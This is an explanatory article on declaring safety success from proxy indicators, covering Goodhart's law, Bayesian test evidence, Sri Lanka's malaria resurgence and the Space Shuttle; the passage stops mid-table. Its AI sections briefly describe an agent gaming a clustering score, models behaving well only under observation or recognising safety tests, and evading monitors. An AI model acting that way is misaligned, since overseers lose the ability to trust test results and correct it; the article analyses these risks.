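# Premature declarations of safety success based on proxy indicators

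## Declaring success when safety itself cannot be observed

A premature declaration of safety success is an announcement or decision that treats a danger as over before the evidence supports that conclusion. People who manage a danger can rarely observe safety directly, so they rely on things that tend to accompany it, such as falling case numbers, clean inspections or a run of uneventful flights. At some point they take a good reading as proof that the work is finished. Health agencies, space programmes, armies and weapons inspectors have all done this. Companies and governments that deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same temptation. These AI systems write software, carry out research and act on computers with little supervision, and some researchers expect them to become capable of causing a catastrophe.

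Planners need some way to know when a strategy against such a catastrophe has worked. They cannot measure AI safety directly, the way an engineer reads a boiler's pressure off a gauge, so they track a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for what they care about. They run into trouble when they forget that the proxy is a substitute.

### End states and theories of victory

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from military planning. An *end state* is the lasting condition that a strategy aims at. In *JP 3-0*, the American armed forces' manual for joint operations, forces carry out tasks to create effects, create effects to achieve objectives, and achieve objectives to attain the end state. Staff officers can check most of these steps by observation, but they have to argue about whether the objectives add up to the end state.

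A *theory of victory* makes that argument explicit. Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, defines it as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. He complains that ordinary strategy documents can line up ends, ways and means and still leave out why the means should produce the end. Nobody can test a causal story that hasn't been written down, and on inspection it may turn out to be a slogan or wishful thinking about the adversary. In a shorter essay for War on the Rocks, *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, he describes the missing content as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behaviour will change the other's.

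Roberts also records a rival term, "theory of success", which its supporters prefer when the aim is not to defeat anyone. That term seems to suit AI safety better, but Convergence Analysis, a research group, kept "theory of victory" when it applied the idea to AI governance. The group defines a theory of victory as an endgame and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The endgame is *existential security*, a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The group discusses three routes to this state without choosing among them: an international moratorium, a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to enforce security, and a deliberate lead for defensive technology.

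Convergence Analysis argues that any non-negligible existential risk makes catastrophe almost certain, given enough time. This is its reply to the objection that risk management never ends and risk never becomes negligible. The argument holds for a constant risk. At 1% a year, for example, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%. But if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough, the total can stay small forever, and this might happen in a world that steadily improved its safeguards. The group's proposed standard is still demanding, since it requires an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which no one can confirm by waiting.

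### Declarations and what follows them

PolicyEd's *Think Before You Act* gives the unconditional surrender of the Axis powers in the Second World War as an example of a clear end state, which few conflicts have. *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) argues that victory in war is "an assessment, not a fact or condition". Others may reject that assessment, and later generations may revise it. For example, the First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918, but historians now tend to see a military success that left the underlying political quarrels unsettled and made some of them worse. Bartholomees even thinks that credible politicians with convincing evidence "can proclaim victory and simply establish the fact".

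The analogy with AI fails here. Public opinion partly determines whether a war counts as a victory, but it doesn't determine whether a system is safe. If a system would do catastrophic harm under certain conditions, it would still do so even if everyone agreed it was safe. Clausewitz, whom Bartholomees quotes, counted the enemy's open admission of defeat among the elements of victory, but a hidden software fault gives no comparable sign that it has been eliminated.

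A *declaration* of safety treats safety as achieved, whether through a public statement, a formal change of status or a quiet decision to spend less. It is premature if the evidence at the time did not support it, even if it later proves correct by luck. A declaration is usually followed by a *stand-down*, a reduction of protective effort in which monitors move to other work, budgets shrink and approvals get quicker. Most of the harm comes from the stand-down, because the protective effort may have been what kept the proxy looking good. If the stand-down cuts monitoring, people are also less likely to notice the mistake, and the lack of reported problems then looks like confirmation.

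### Why nobody can read the AI end state directly

An AI catastrophe would be a rare event, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in one world and 1% in another. The first world has an expected time to failure of a thousand years, which would meet Convergence Analysis's standard, while the second has one of a hundred years, which would not. The chance of getting through any given decade without a catastrophe is still 99% in the first world and about 90% in the second, so one should expect a safe decade in both. Similarly, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence Analysis denies that the world has reached existential security from nuclear weapons, because mutual deterrence protects only as long as the nuclear powers behave more or less like rational agents.

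The failure may also come after the declaration of success. A model could behave well while people watch it closely and badly once they trust it with more authority. In a more ordinary case, a developer could connect the same model to new tools a year after testing ends. In both cases, the conditions that matter do not yet exist at the time of the declaration, so even a thorough examination of present conditions will not reveal them.

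Car makers can crash cars to learn about crashes, but the equivalent test for an AI system is too dangerous to run. To know for certain whether a system would take an opportunity to do irreversible harm, testers would have to give it a real one. They use simulated servers and fictional companies instead, and then have to argue that the system's behavior in these simulations predicts its behavior in the real world.

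### The four proxies in use for AI

Planners have mostly relied on four kinds of indirect evidence. *Test scores* record how a model behaves on fixed tasks or in staged situations, including audits in which other AI models do the probing and grading. *Absence of incidents* means that whatever reporting system exists contains no incidents. *Signed commitments* are developers' promises, such as to test a model before release or to hold it back if it proves too dangerous. *Coverage* is the share of relevant systems that inspectors examine, though public reports tend to give only the number of models that a government institute has tested.

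Test scores, company commitments and counts of completed tests are all worth having, but some are much less direct evidence of safety than others. A test score at least concerns how a system behaves, while a commitment concerns what a company says it will do and a count of tests concerns what an institute has done. An institute could achieve perfect coverage by testing every model in the world, even if it found all of them dangerous.

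A good score on a proxy can mislead because a person or an AI system has gamed it, even without malice. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to improve a system that sorted items into nested clusters. The agent was scored on how coherent the clusters were. It raised its score by making more and finer clusters, until the deeper levels held one item each and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another measure of usability. Across 15 runs totaling more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, and the researchers concluded that the conflict between the criteria was structural.

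A safety indicator can also mislead without anyone manipulating it, because people draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate number. They take "no reported incidents" to mean "no incidents", or "the institute tested thirty models" to mean "thirty models are safe". The solution is to state what the number would have been if the system had been dangerous, not to improve the metric.

A proxy that once tracked the goal can stop doing so when conditions change. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Similarly, a set of safety questions that separated careful chatbots from careless ones may be of little use for assessing a system that runs unattended on a company's servers for a week. Such a test needs to be replaced, even if its users report the results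 honestly.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The best-known account is that proxies fail when people act on them. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, a similar principle from social policy, is that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors.

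Manheim and Garrabrant aim to classify the mechanisms grouped under Goodhart's law. They define a *Goodhart effect* as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator accepts any state of the world in which M reaches some threshold c, and raising c increases the optimisation pressure.

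Noise alone is enough to cause **regressional Goodhart**. Suppose a metric M equals the goal G plus random error. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error, so the goal will tend to fall short of the metric. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, a case that scores 3 on the metric has an expected goal value of only 1.5. For example, if a developer trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score, that version is probably good but almost certainly not as good as its score. It is fair to call this the most fundamental variant, as Manheim and Garrabrant do, since it affects every inexact metric. It is also fair to call it the easiest to beat, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) does, since a Bayesian can discount the score.

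The discount depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation under different assumptions about the error. With normally distributed errors, the effect stays weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous genuine successes, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top scores, where a higher M tends to mean a lower G.

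**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, fewer alarms from an automatic monitor may well indicate better conduct, but if developers select for a model that triggers no alarms at all, they may get one whose actions the monitor cannot interpret. This is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because data from the ordinary range don't show that the relationship will break down.

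**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone intervenes on something that merely accompanied the goal. Suppose that careful developers tend to write long safety reports. A rule that requires long reports will produce them without necessarily making developers more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel case from AI training: if good answers happen to be long because they are informative, a system that rewards length will get longer answers that are no better. This can happen even when the regulator understands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who understands the wind perfectly and then builds so many windmills that they alter it. Similarly, a stand-down can worsen a safety record if it removes the protection that kept incidents down.

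**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own aims. The purest case would be a model that recognises a safety test and behaves well for its duration. A company that trains its model on questions resembling the test would be a more ordinary case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this variant out, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies. It adds that later systems might well be capable of them, and that its own results could then break down.

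The variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, and real cases are seldom easy to classify. Their scheme also doesn't cover every misuse of a proxy, because a Goodhart effect requires optimisation. An official who misreads a proxy that nobody has tried to improve has made a different mistake.

### From incomplete proxies to disaster

According to a familiar argument, optimising an incomplete proxy will end in catastrophe, because we cannot write down everything we care about and a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever we omit. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Neth examines when this argument holds.

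He starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In it, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all of them, the proxy depends on only some, and resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value, because if one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count, and score higher.

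This does not yet show that anyone is worse off. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, and the budget permits only combinations with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best reachable point has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner who measures only x ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Someone who began with 3 of each therefore falls from 6 to 4.25, while someone who began with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

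Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell close the gap with a mathematical condition called Compactness. Neth finds it both too weak and too strong. It guarantees harm only if the floor of some omitted feature lies low enough, which it may not, and it excludes every utility function on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every reachable state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature stays above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
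- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every reachable state that has it at the floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

Actual Balance is the assumption that matters for safety work, and it is plausible in many cases. For example, a laboratory's staff might divide their time between raising benchmark scores and open-ended searching for problems that no benchmark covers. If only the scores count, the staff will eventually stop searching, and the higher scores probably would not make up for that.

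But Neth acknowledges that the result has limits. It concerns the long run and gives no rate, so a proxy may do good for years before it does harm. The model includes no strategic opponents and mostly sets uncertainty aside. An outcome can also be "worse than today" and still be far from disastrous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, says that a proxy's failure does not by itself establish an existential outcome, and that anyone who asserts one must still connect the mechanism to a permanent endpoint and explain why people could not recover. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines which formal models could be informative about an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, a question that remains unsettled.

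Maier, Maier and David (2025) are less reassured. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful, that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation pressure, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim is more secure than the second, which rests on the view that real discrepancies between proxy and intention are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a mild outcome. They argue for that view on grounds of plausibility rather than by measuring an actual system.

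The remedy Neth finds most promising is to optimise the proxy for a while, stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. This only works if someone can tell whether things are getting worse, which he admits is often hard because the effects may be delayed or have other causes. For the AI end state, planners cannot tell. A critic of premature declarations only needs to show that a good score on a proxy stops being good evidence of safety once the proxy has been optimised hard enough, and need not argue that disaster follows.

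### What one passed test is worth

How good the evidence is depends on a quantity that headline scores leave out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes it visible. For a system that has passed a safety test:

P(safe given pass) = P(pass given safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass given safe) × P(safe) + P(pass given unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a system is safe before testing it, and safe systems pass the test 95% of the time. Imagine a thousand such systems, 700 safe and 300 unsafe. Of the safe ones, 665 pass. If unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, another 180 pass, so 665 of the 845 that pass are safe. A pass therefore raises the assessor's confidence from 70% to about 79%. If unsafe systems pass only 5% of the time, just 15 of them pass, and a pass raises confidence to about 98%.

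Both tests produce the same certificate, and safe systems pass them at the same rate. Raising that rate would hardly help. Even if every safe system passed the weaker test, a pass would raise confidence that a system is safe only to about 80%. The value of a pass depends almost entirely on how often an unsafe system would also pass. One minus that rate is the test's *detection power*, the probability that it would reveal a problem that exists. The weaker test has a detection power of 40% and the stronger one 95%. If safe and unsafe systems pass a test equally often, a pass provides no evidence of safety, however difficult the test looks.

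Failing a weak test can be decent evidence that a system is unsafe, even when passing it is poor evidence of safety. Failing the weaker test lowers the probability that the system is safe from 70% to about 23%, while passing would have raised it by only nine points.

The rule also applies to observing a system over time. If an unsafe system had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in a given year, and a safe one had none, a year without incidents would raise the assessor's confidence from 70% to about 72%. The rule also shows how much a Goodhart effect weakens a test. If developers trained their models on material close to the stronger test until unsafe systems passed it 60% of the time instead of 5%, the reported result would be the same, but the assessor's confidence after a pass would be 79% instead of 98%.

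The starting figure of 70% is a judgement, and assessors will differ over it. One who began at 30% would reach only about 40% after a pass on the weaker test, but 89% after a pass on the stronger one, so a powerful test narrows such disagreements. Several tests can narrow them further, provided they do not all miss the same faults. Detection power is harder to obtain than the starting figure. Testers can estimate it by building systems with deliberately planted faults and counting how many the test catches, but the estimate applies to other faults only if they resemble the planted ones.

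## Malaria in Sri Lanka: the failed elimination of 1963 and the certified one of 2016

Sri Lanka's malaria count of 1963 was an accurate proxy that misled people, although nobody had gamed it. By spraying insecticide against the mosquitoes that carry the disease, the island, then known as Ceylon, cut its cases from millions a year to 17 in less than two decades. It then withdrew most of the spraying, and six years later it recorded more than half a million cases. A second campaign ended local transmission in 2012, and that result has lasted so far.

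### From millions of cases to 17

Malaria epidemics used to strike Sri Lanka every three to five years, usually when rain was scarce. The main carrier, the mosquito *Anopheles culicifacies*, breeds in still or slow water, and drought turns rivers into pools. The worst epidemic, in 1934–35, killed about 80,000 people.

In 1945 the government began spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. *A. culicifacies* was an easy target because it rests indoors after feeding. *Malaria resurgence*, a systematic review of malaria's returns around the world (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), puts the island's cases at 2.8 million in 1946. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) gives 91,990 for 1953. Officials reduced spraying in 1954 because cases were falling, but malaria rose and they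 quickly resumed full spraying. They therefore had some direct evidence of what would happen without spraying nine years before they cut it on a larger scale.

In 1955 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted global malaria eradication as its goal. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) explains that the plan drew on experience in Greece. Its first principle was that if transmission stopped completely in an area for a few years, spraying could end without malaria coming back. Planners also had a reason to hurry, because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT. WHO's experts divided a national campaign into preparation, attack (spraying every house), consolidation (spraying stops and staff look for remaining cases) and maintenance (ordinary health services take over). WHO would recognise a region as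 free of malaria after three years without an *indigenous* case, meaning one caught locally rather than abroad.

The experts' advice on when to move from attack to consolidation was at first only that the search for cases should intensify once numbers fell to "manageable proportions". *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that campaign managers found this too vague and asked for something more precise. The experts then supplied three indicators: annual cases should be below 0.5 per 1,000 people (later 0.1), staff should test the blood of more than 10% of people in malarious areas each year, and fewer than 5% of the samples should be positive. They insisted that local experience should still guide the decision, but managers soon treated the numbers as thresholds for moving to the next phase.

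Sri Lanka launched its eradication programme in 1958. Malaria was already under reasonable control, so the government skipped the preparatory phase and put the dry zone, where the disease was endemic, straight into the attack phase. The wetter parts went into the consolidation phase. In May 1960 health workers surveyed a fifth of the island's infants and found no malaria. This was good evidence that transmission had been very low, since any infected infant must have caught the disease recently. In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 imported and six indigenous. WHO's stricter limit would have allowed roughly a thousand cases in its population of about ten million.

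### Stopping the spraying

Sources disagree about when the spraying stopped. Karunaweera and colleagues say that officials halted it in April 1963, except for barrier spraying around jungle areas. Cohen and colleagues place the halt after the move to consolidation in 1964, as does *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017). The most likely explanation is that spraying largely stopped in 1963, before the dry zone formally changed phase. If so, officials cannot have based the decision on the count of 17 cases, which covers the whole of 1963. They must have relied on the earlier decline and on surveys such as the one in 1960.

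New cases appeared within months, and sprayers went back to the affected areas, but the wider stand-down continued. The authorities disbanded many spray teams. They also reallocated malaria funds and moved staff to other disease programmes (Cousins, 2017, *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria*). The country recorded 150 cases in 1964 and more each year from 1965, and a nationwide epidemic began in 1967.

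Published figures for the epidemic differ mostly because they measure different things. Cohen and colleagues give 538,000 cases for 1969, which is consistent with the 537,700 registered cases in *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* (Zubair, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2008). Abeyasinghe and colleagues give an estimate of 1.5 million cases for 1967 and 1968 together, which presumably includes many people whose blood nobody tested. Some writers date the epidemic to 1967–68 and others to 1968–69, while the national malaria programme lists it as 1967–69. The death toll was surprisingly low, with only five deaths reported in 1969. About 90% of the infections came from *Plasmodium vivax*, the less deadly of the island's two main malaria parasites, and the drug chloroquine was free and widely available.

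Nobody certified Sri Lanka as malaria-free in the 1960s. The six indigenous cases in 1963 ruled that out under WHO's three-year rule. The declaration consisted of the change of phase and the accompanying stand-down. It would be unfair to treat the halt in spraying as simple negligence, since WHO told countries in its plan to stop at about this point. Cohen and colleagues note that several countries followed this guidance without surveillance strong enough to keep malaria out after spraying ended.

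### Why a count of 17 was weak evidence

Epidemiologists describe the strength of transmission with the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of new cases that one case would cause in a population without immunity or control measures. Control measures reduce this number to R_C. If R_C is below one, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the disease dies out. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) explains why this reduction can be temporary. Spraying kills adult mosquitoes, which lowers R_C but not R₀, because the climate, the breeding sites and people's houses are much the same after the sprayers leave.

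Suppose that R₀ is 3 and that spraying brings R_C down to 0.5. A thousand cases then become 500, then 250, and after ten generations about one. If spraying stops at that point, the one remaining case leads to three, then nine, and after another ten generations to about 59,000. (The real number would be lower once immunity built up and people sought treatment.)

A low case count during spraying is therefore good evidence that R_C has been below one, but it is very weak evidence about R₀. A country could have recorded 17 cases during spraying whether or not malaria would return quickly once spraying stopped. That risk of return was what mattered in 1963, and the count had almost no power to detect it. Testing more blood would not have helped, because the count was probably about right.

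After the withdrawal, surveillance became much more important. Recorded cases multiplied about 3,600 times between 1964 and 1969, or roughly fivefold a year. At that steady rate there would have been some 4,000 cases in 1966, or about 0.35 per 1,000 people, which would still have met WHO's original condition for stopping spraying. The real increase was surely less smooth, but the calculation shows how late officials would have noticed the danger if they had waited for the count to cross the threshold again.

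Nájera and colleagues complain that the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration, from 1963 to 1967, and that it ignored thirty years of knowledge about the island's epidemic cycle. Nasir, Amarasekara and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, add that many cases went unreported. Fewer people were looking for malaria, so reports came late and showed only part of the problem. But officials knew of some cases early, since they sent sprayers back to certain areas within months. They seem to have treated these cases as local outbreaks to contain, although they were early evidence that the whole island was still exposed.

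### Complacency, money, rain and resistance

Most accounts blame complacency, which is easy to allege afterwards and, in this case, hard to distinguish from following the plan. Wijesundere and Ramasamy write that the authorities, with elimination in sight, "made a disastrous mistake". A timeline in Reach Project's *Eliminating Malaria in Sri Lanka* (2018) cites declining public interest in the disease and new resettlement.

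Lack of money is a related explanation. The United States had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria account and stopped contributing in 1963, which left WHO less able to give countries technical help. The timing suggests a link, but Nájera and colleagues do not claim that the loss of funding caused Sri Lanka's withdrawal. Success can also cause a shortage of funds. In Thailand, for example, foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970 after the share of positive blood samples had dropped to 1.7%, and six years later the share was 8.0%.

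Abeyasinghe and colleagues also mention reduced rainfall in the wet zone, which would have created new breeding pools. Zubair and colleagues found a link between Sri Lankan epidemics and El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that alters rainfall across the tropics. Between 1870 and 1927, epidemics began in seven of 16 El Niño years and only two of 42 other years. The link did not hold from 1928 to 1980, so an El Niño forecast would have been little use in 1967. Drought may well have affected the timing. But the official list contains no epidemic between 1945–46 and 1967, although the island used to have one every few years. Rainfall presumably varied in those two decades as well, and spraying is the obvious reason why no epidemic followed.

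Mosquito resistance to DDT is the weakest explanation for the start of the epidemic. Scientists first found resistance in Sri Lanka in 1969, when cases were already in the hundreds of thousands. Resistance could have been spreading unnoticed before then, but the first new cases appeared soon after the spray teams had left. DDT probably kept some of its effect when the teams returned, although Nasir and colleagues say resistance had made it ineffective. Zubair and colleagues report that renewed control brought cases down markedly after the epidemic, and the country did not replace DDT until 1977.

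Cohen and colleagues compared such explanations across 75 resurgences in 61 countries. Published accounts attributed 68 of the 75 (91%) at least partly to a weakened control programme, 44 (59%) to conditions that had become more favourable to malaria, and 24 (32%) to resistance in mosquitoes or parasites. The categories overlap. For Sri Lanka, the review lists the end of spraying as the cause, made worse by weaker surveillance and by people moving for mining and farming. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims (16%) came with any detailed analysis, although 27 of those 45 also attributed the resurgence to a weakened programme. The review included only resurgences, so it cannot show how often a programme weakened without one following.

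Better evidence comes from places where spraying stopped by design. At Garki in Nigeria, a trial programme cut the share of people carrying the parasite to under 5%, but the share returned to about 50% soon after the trial ended. In Uganda, as *Resurgent and delayed malaria* recounts, malaria surged when a spraying programme stopped and came back under control when spraying resumed. Sri Lanka was probably not very different, but Karunaweera and colleagues call the exact reason for the failure unclear, because few documents from the period survive and nobody kept samples of the parasites or mosquitoes. The end of spraying probably made a large epidemic possible, while drought and migration affected when it came and how fast it spread.

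### The second campaign and the certificate

Sri Lanka spent the next three decades controlling malaria without eliminating it, and had 680,000 cases in the 1987 epidemic. Confirmed infections fell from 264,549 in 1999 to 198 in 2007, despite a civil war that lasted until 2009. The health ministry's Anti Malaria Campaign relied on mobile clinics, treated bed nets and targeted spraying.

Premaratne, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2019), several of whom ran or supported this work, describe it in *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka*. By 2004 the country had fewer than one case per 1,000 people, low enough to begin the formal run-up to elimination. This time the campaign did not act on low case numbers alone, and it waited until 2008 because the war made it hard to reach the north and east.

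From 2008, staff investigated every case. By the end of the campaign, doctors had to report a confirmed case within 24 hours and investigators had to start work within 48. Within 72 hours, a team would begin testing people living within about a kilometre of the patient. *P. vivax* can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse, so the army, which had most of the last cases, kept infected soldiers in barracks until they finished a 14-day course of treatment. Sri Lanka recorded its last indigenous case in October 2012. Laboratories still examined about a million blood samples a year afterwards, roughly one for every 20 people.

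WHO certified Sri Lanka as malaria-free in September 2016. To qualify, a country must have gone three consecutive years without an indigenous case, have surveillance good enough to have found any, and have a credible plan to prevent malaria's return. Imported cases do not count against it, and neither does a single local infection. According to Nasir and colleagues, malaria counts as re-established only when the same area has three or more indigenous cases of the same species each year for three consecutive years.

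WHO's scheme already included the three-year requirement in the 1950s, but it then applied after routine spraying had stopped. A country that met it would have shown that malaria stayed away for at least three years without spraying. This was a sensible test, and Sri Lanka failed it within months. The mistake was to continue the stand-down after that failure. In the second campaign, by contrast, Sri Lanka kept up targeted mosquito control, blood testing and case investigation throughout the three years. Its certificate is therefore good evidence that the country had stopped transmission and could keep it stopped, but not that the work can end. Under WHO's guidelines, certified countries should keep spending at least as much on preventing malaria's return as they spent just before elimination.

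Since the 2016 certification, Sri Lanka has mostly acted as if malaria could return. Mobile teams test high-risk groups, such as returning peacekeepers and migrants, and travellers to malarious countries can get free preventive drugs. In 2018 an imported case led to a local infection for the first time since elimination, and health workers prevented any further spread. The Anti Malaria Campaign's *National Strategic Plan for Prevention of Re-establishment of malaria in Sri Lanka* covers 2023 to 2027, and WHO's *World Malaria Day* (2023) includes a promise to train staff who have never worked through an outbreak. In April 2026 WHO still called the work of preventing re-establishment critical, because mosquitoes that can carry the parasite live across the island.

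Maintaining funding may be harder. WHO's representative in the country told Cousins that he expected funders to ask, once malaria had gone, "Why should I give you money?" The regional officers responsible for malaria also have to deal with dengue, and Sri Lanka had 51,659 cases of it in 2018.

### Suppression and stable elimination

Under *suppression*, control measures keep malaria rare, and it will return when they stop. Under *stable elimination*, it stays away even after the main measures end. The number of cases can be the same in both conditions, even zero.

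Stable elimination is more common than Sri Lanka's first attempt suggests. Smith and colleagues compared 99 national elimination programmes. Malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries that had failed to eliminate it but in only four of the 50 that had succeeded, even though few of those 50 still had measures to reduce transmission and travellers kept bringing the parasite in. In 30 countries with usable data, each imported case led to about 0.04 local ones on average. Malaria had once sustained itself in all of these countries, so Smith and colleagues infer that the potential for transmission had fallen at least fiftyfold.

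Several things may explain why elimination lasted in the successful countries. They were richer and had less malaria to begin with. Economic growth brought better houses and moved people into towns, where there are fewer mosquitoes per person. People who have lost their immunity also fall ill when infected and seek treatment, so they spend less time infecting mosquitoes. This last reason depends on a working health service, so even a country with stable elimination may be able to give up spraying but not clinics that recognise malaria.

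Elimination can also be less stable than it looked. Mauritius received its certificate in 1973 and relaxed its controls. Malaria returned in 1975, after a cyclone created new breeding sites and workers arrived from India to help rebuild, and the island did not eliminate it again until 1998. Armenia eliminated malaria in 1963 and stayed free of it for three decades, including several years with very little mosquito control. Then war in the region displaced thousands of people, some of them infected, and local transmission resumed in 1994.

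Nobody knows for certain which condition Sri Lanka is in today. From 2013 to 2016 it recorded 221 imported cases and no local infections, so its R_C must be very low. But those patients received prompt treatment, and investigators tested the people around them, so the record cannot show what would happen without that effort. Economic development has replaced many of the mud houses in which malaria used to thrive, and this has probably reduced R₀ as well. Nasir and colleagues nevertheless consider the country at constant risk because of its climate, its mosquitoes and the steady arrival of imported cases. Scientists have also found *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that spreads malaria in Indian cities, in the northern district of Mannar.

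## The Space Shuttle, declared operational after four flights

In July 1982 the United States declared its Space Shuttle operational after four test flights, all of which had brought their crews home. This was far less evidence than Sri Lanka's malaria count, which covered a whole population for a year. From four successful flights, the American space agency, NASA, could hardly rule out that the vehicle would fail on half its flights. Challenger broke up on the 25th mission and Columbia on the 113th, killing seven people each time.

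### The declaration of 4 July 1982

The Shuttle consisted of a winged Orbiter, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. NASA committed itself to routine flight before the Shuttle was built, winning support in the early 1970s by promising cheap, frequent flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the economic case depended on 50 missions a year.

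Columbia first flew in April 1981. The *Report to the President* (1986) by the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, records that NASA planned six orbital test flights, cut the series to four, and met 95% of the programme's objectives. The 95% measured how much of the test plan NASA had completed, not how safe the vehicle was. When Columbia landed from its fourth flight on Independence Day, President Reagan announced that from the next flight the Shuttles would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space".

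The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives two reasons, neither related to safety, for declaring the Shuttle operational after only four flights. NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, which would not go ahead while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. In 1983 NASA's administrator, James Beggs, argued that work on the station could start at any time because "the Shuttle is now operational". NASA was also competing with Ariane, a European rocket, for contracts to launch commercial satellites.

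### What "operational" changed

NASA used "operational" to mean that payloads would take precedence over testing the spacecraft and that crews would be larger. As the Rogers Commission complained, the word wrongly suggested to people outside the agency that the Shuttle was something like an airline.

NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by the end of the decade. It had once expected to prepare a returned Orbiter for its next flight in ten working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. Passengers now included a senator, a congressman, employees of private companies and, on Challenger's last flight, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. None of them had a means of escape, because NASA had accepted a design without one, believing the Shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

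NASA kept its teams, unlike Sri Lanka, which had disbanded its sprayers, but it spread them over more flights, so each flight received less attention. Retirements, hiring freezes and transfers to the space station programme also reduced the number of skilled staff while the flight rate was rising. The Rogers Commission found that spare parts were scarce, crews were getting less time to train, and some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident with liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch on 6 January 1986. The commission suggested that managers "may have forgotten" that the Shuttle was still in research and development.

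NASA also learned less from the later flights than their number suggests. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the deputy to NASA's head of safety says the agency certified components and then stopped taking data. He says NASA had "maybe three or four tests from the first development flights", although people assumed that 28 flights had produced 28 times as much data.

### How likely was a loss?

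Before Challenger, NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 10,000 per flight, according to an official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman contrasts working engineers' estimate of roughly 1 in 100 with some managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. He points out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

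Many of the official risk estimates came from studies of one mission, the launch of the plutonium-powered Galileo probe, for which the government required a risk assessment. IEEE Spectrum traced the origin of these estimates. The J. H. Wiggins Company found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the study decided that the Shuttle's boosters would do better and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Teledyne Energy Systems, which reviewed this work for the Air Force, called the assigned risk levels arbitrary and went back to the launch data.

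| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Loss of a Shuttle during launch |
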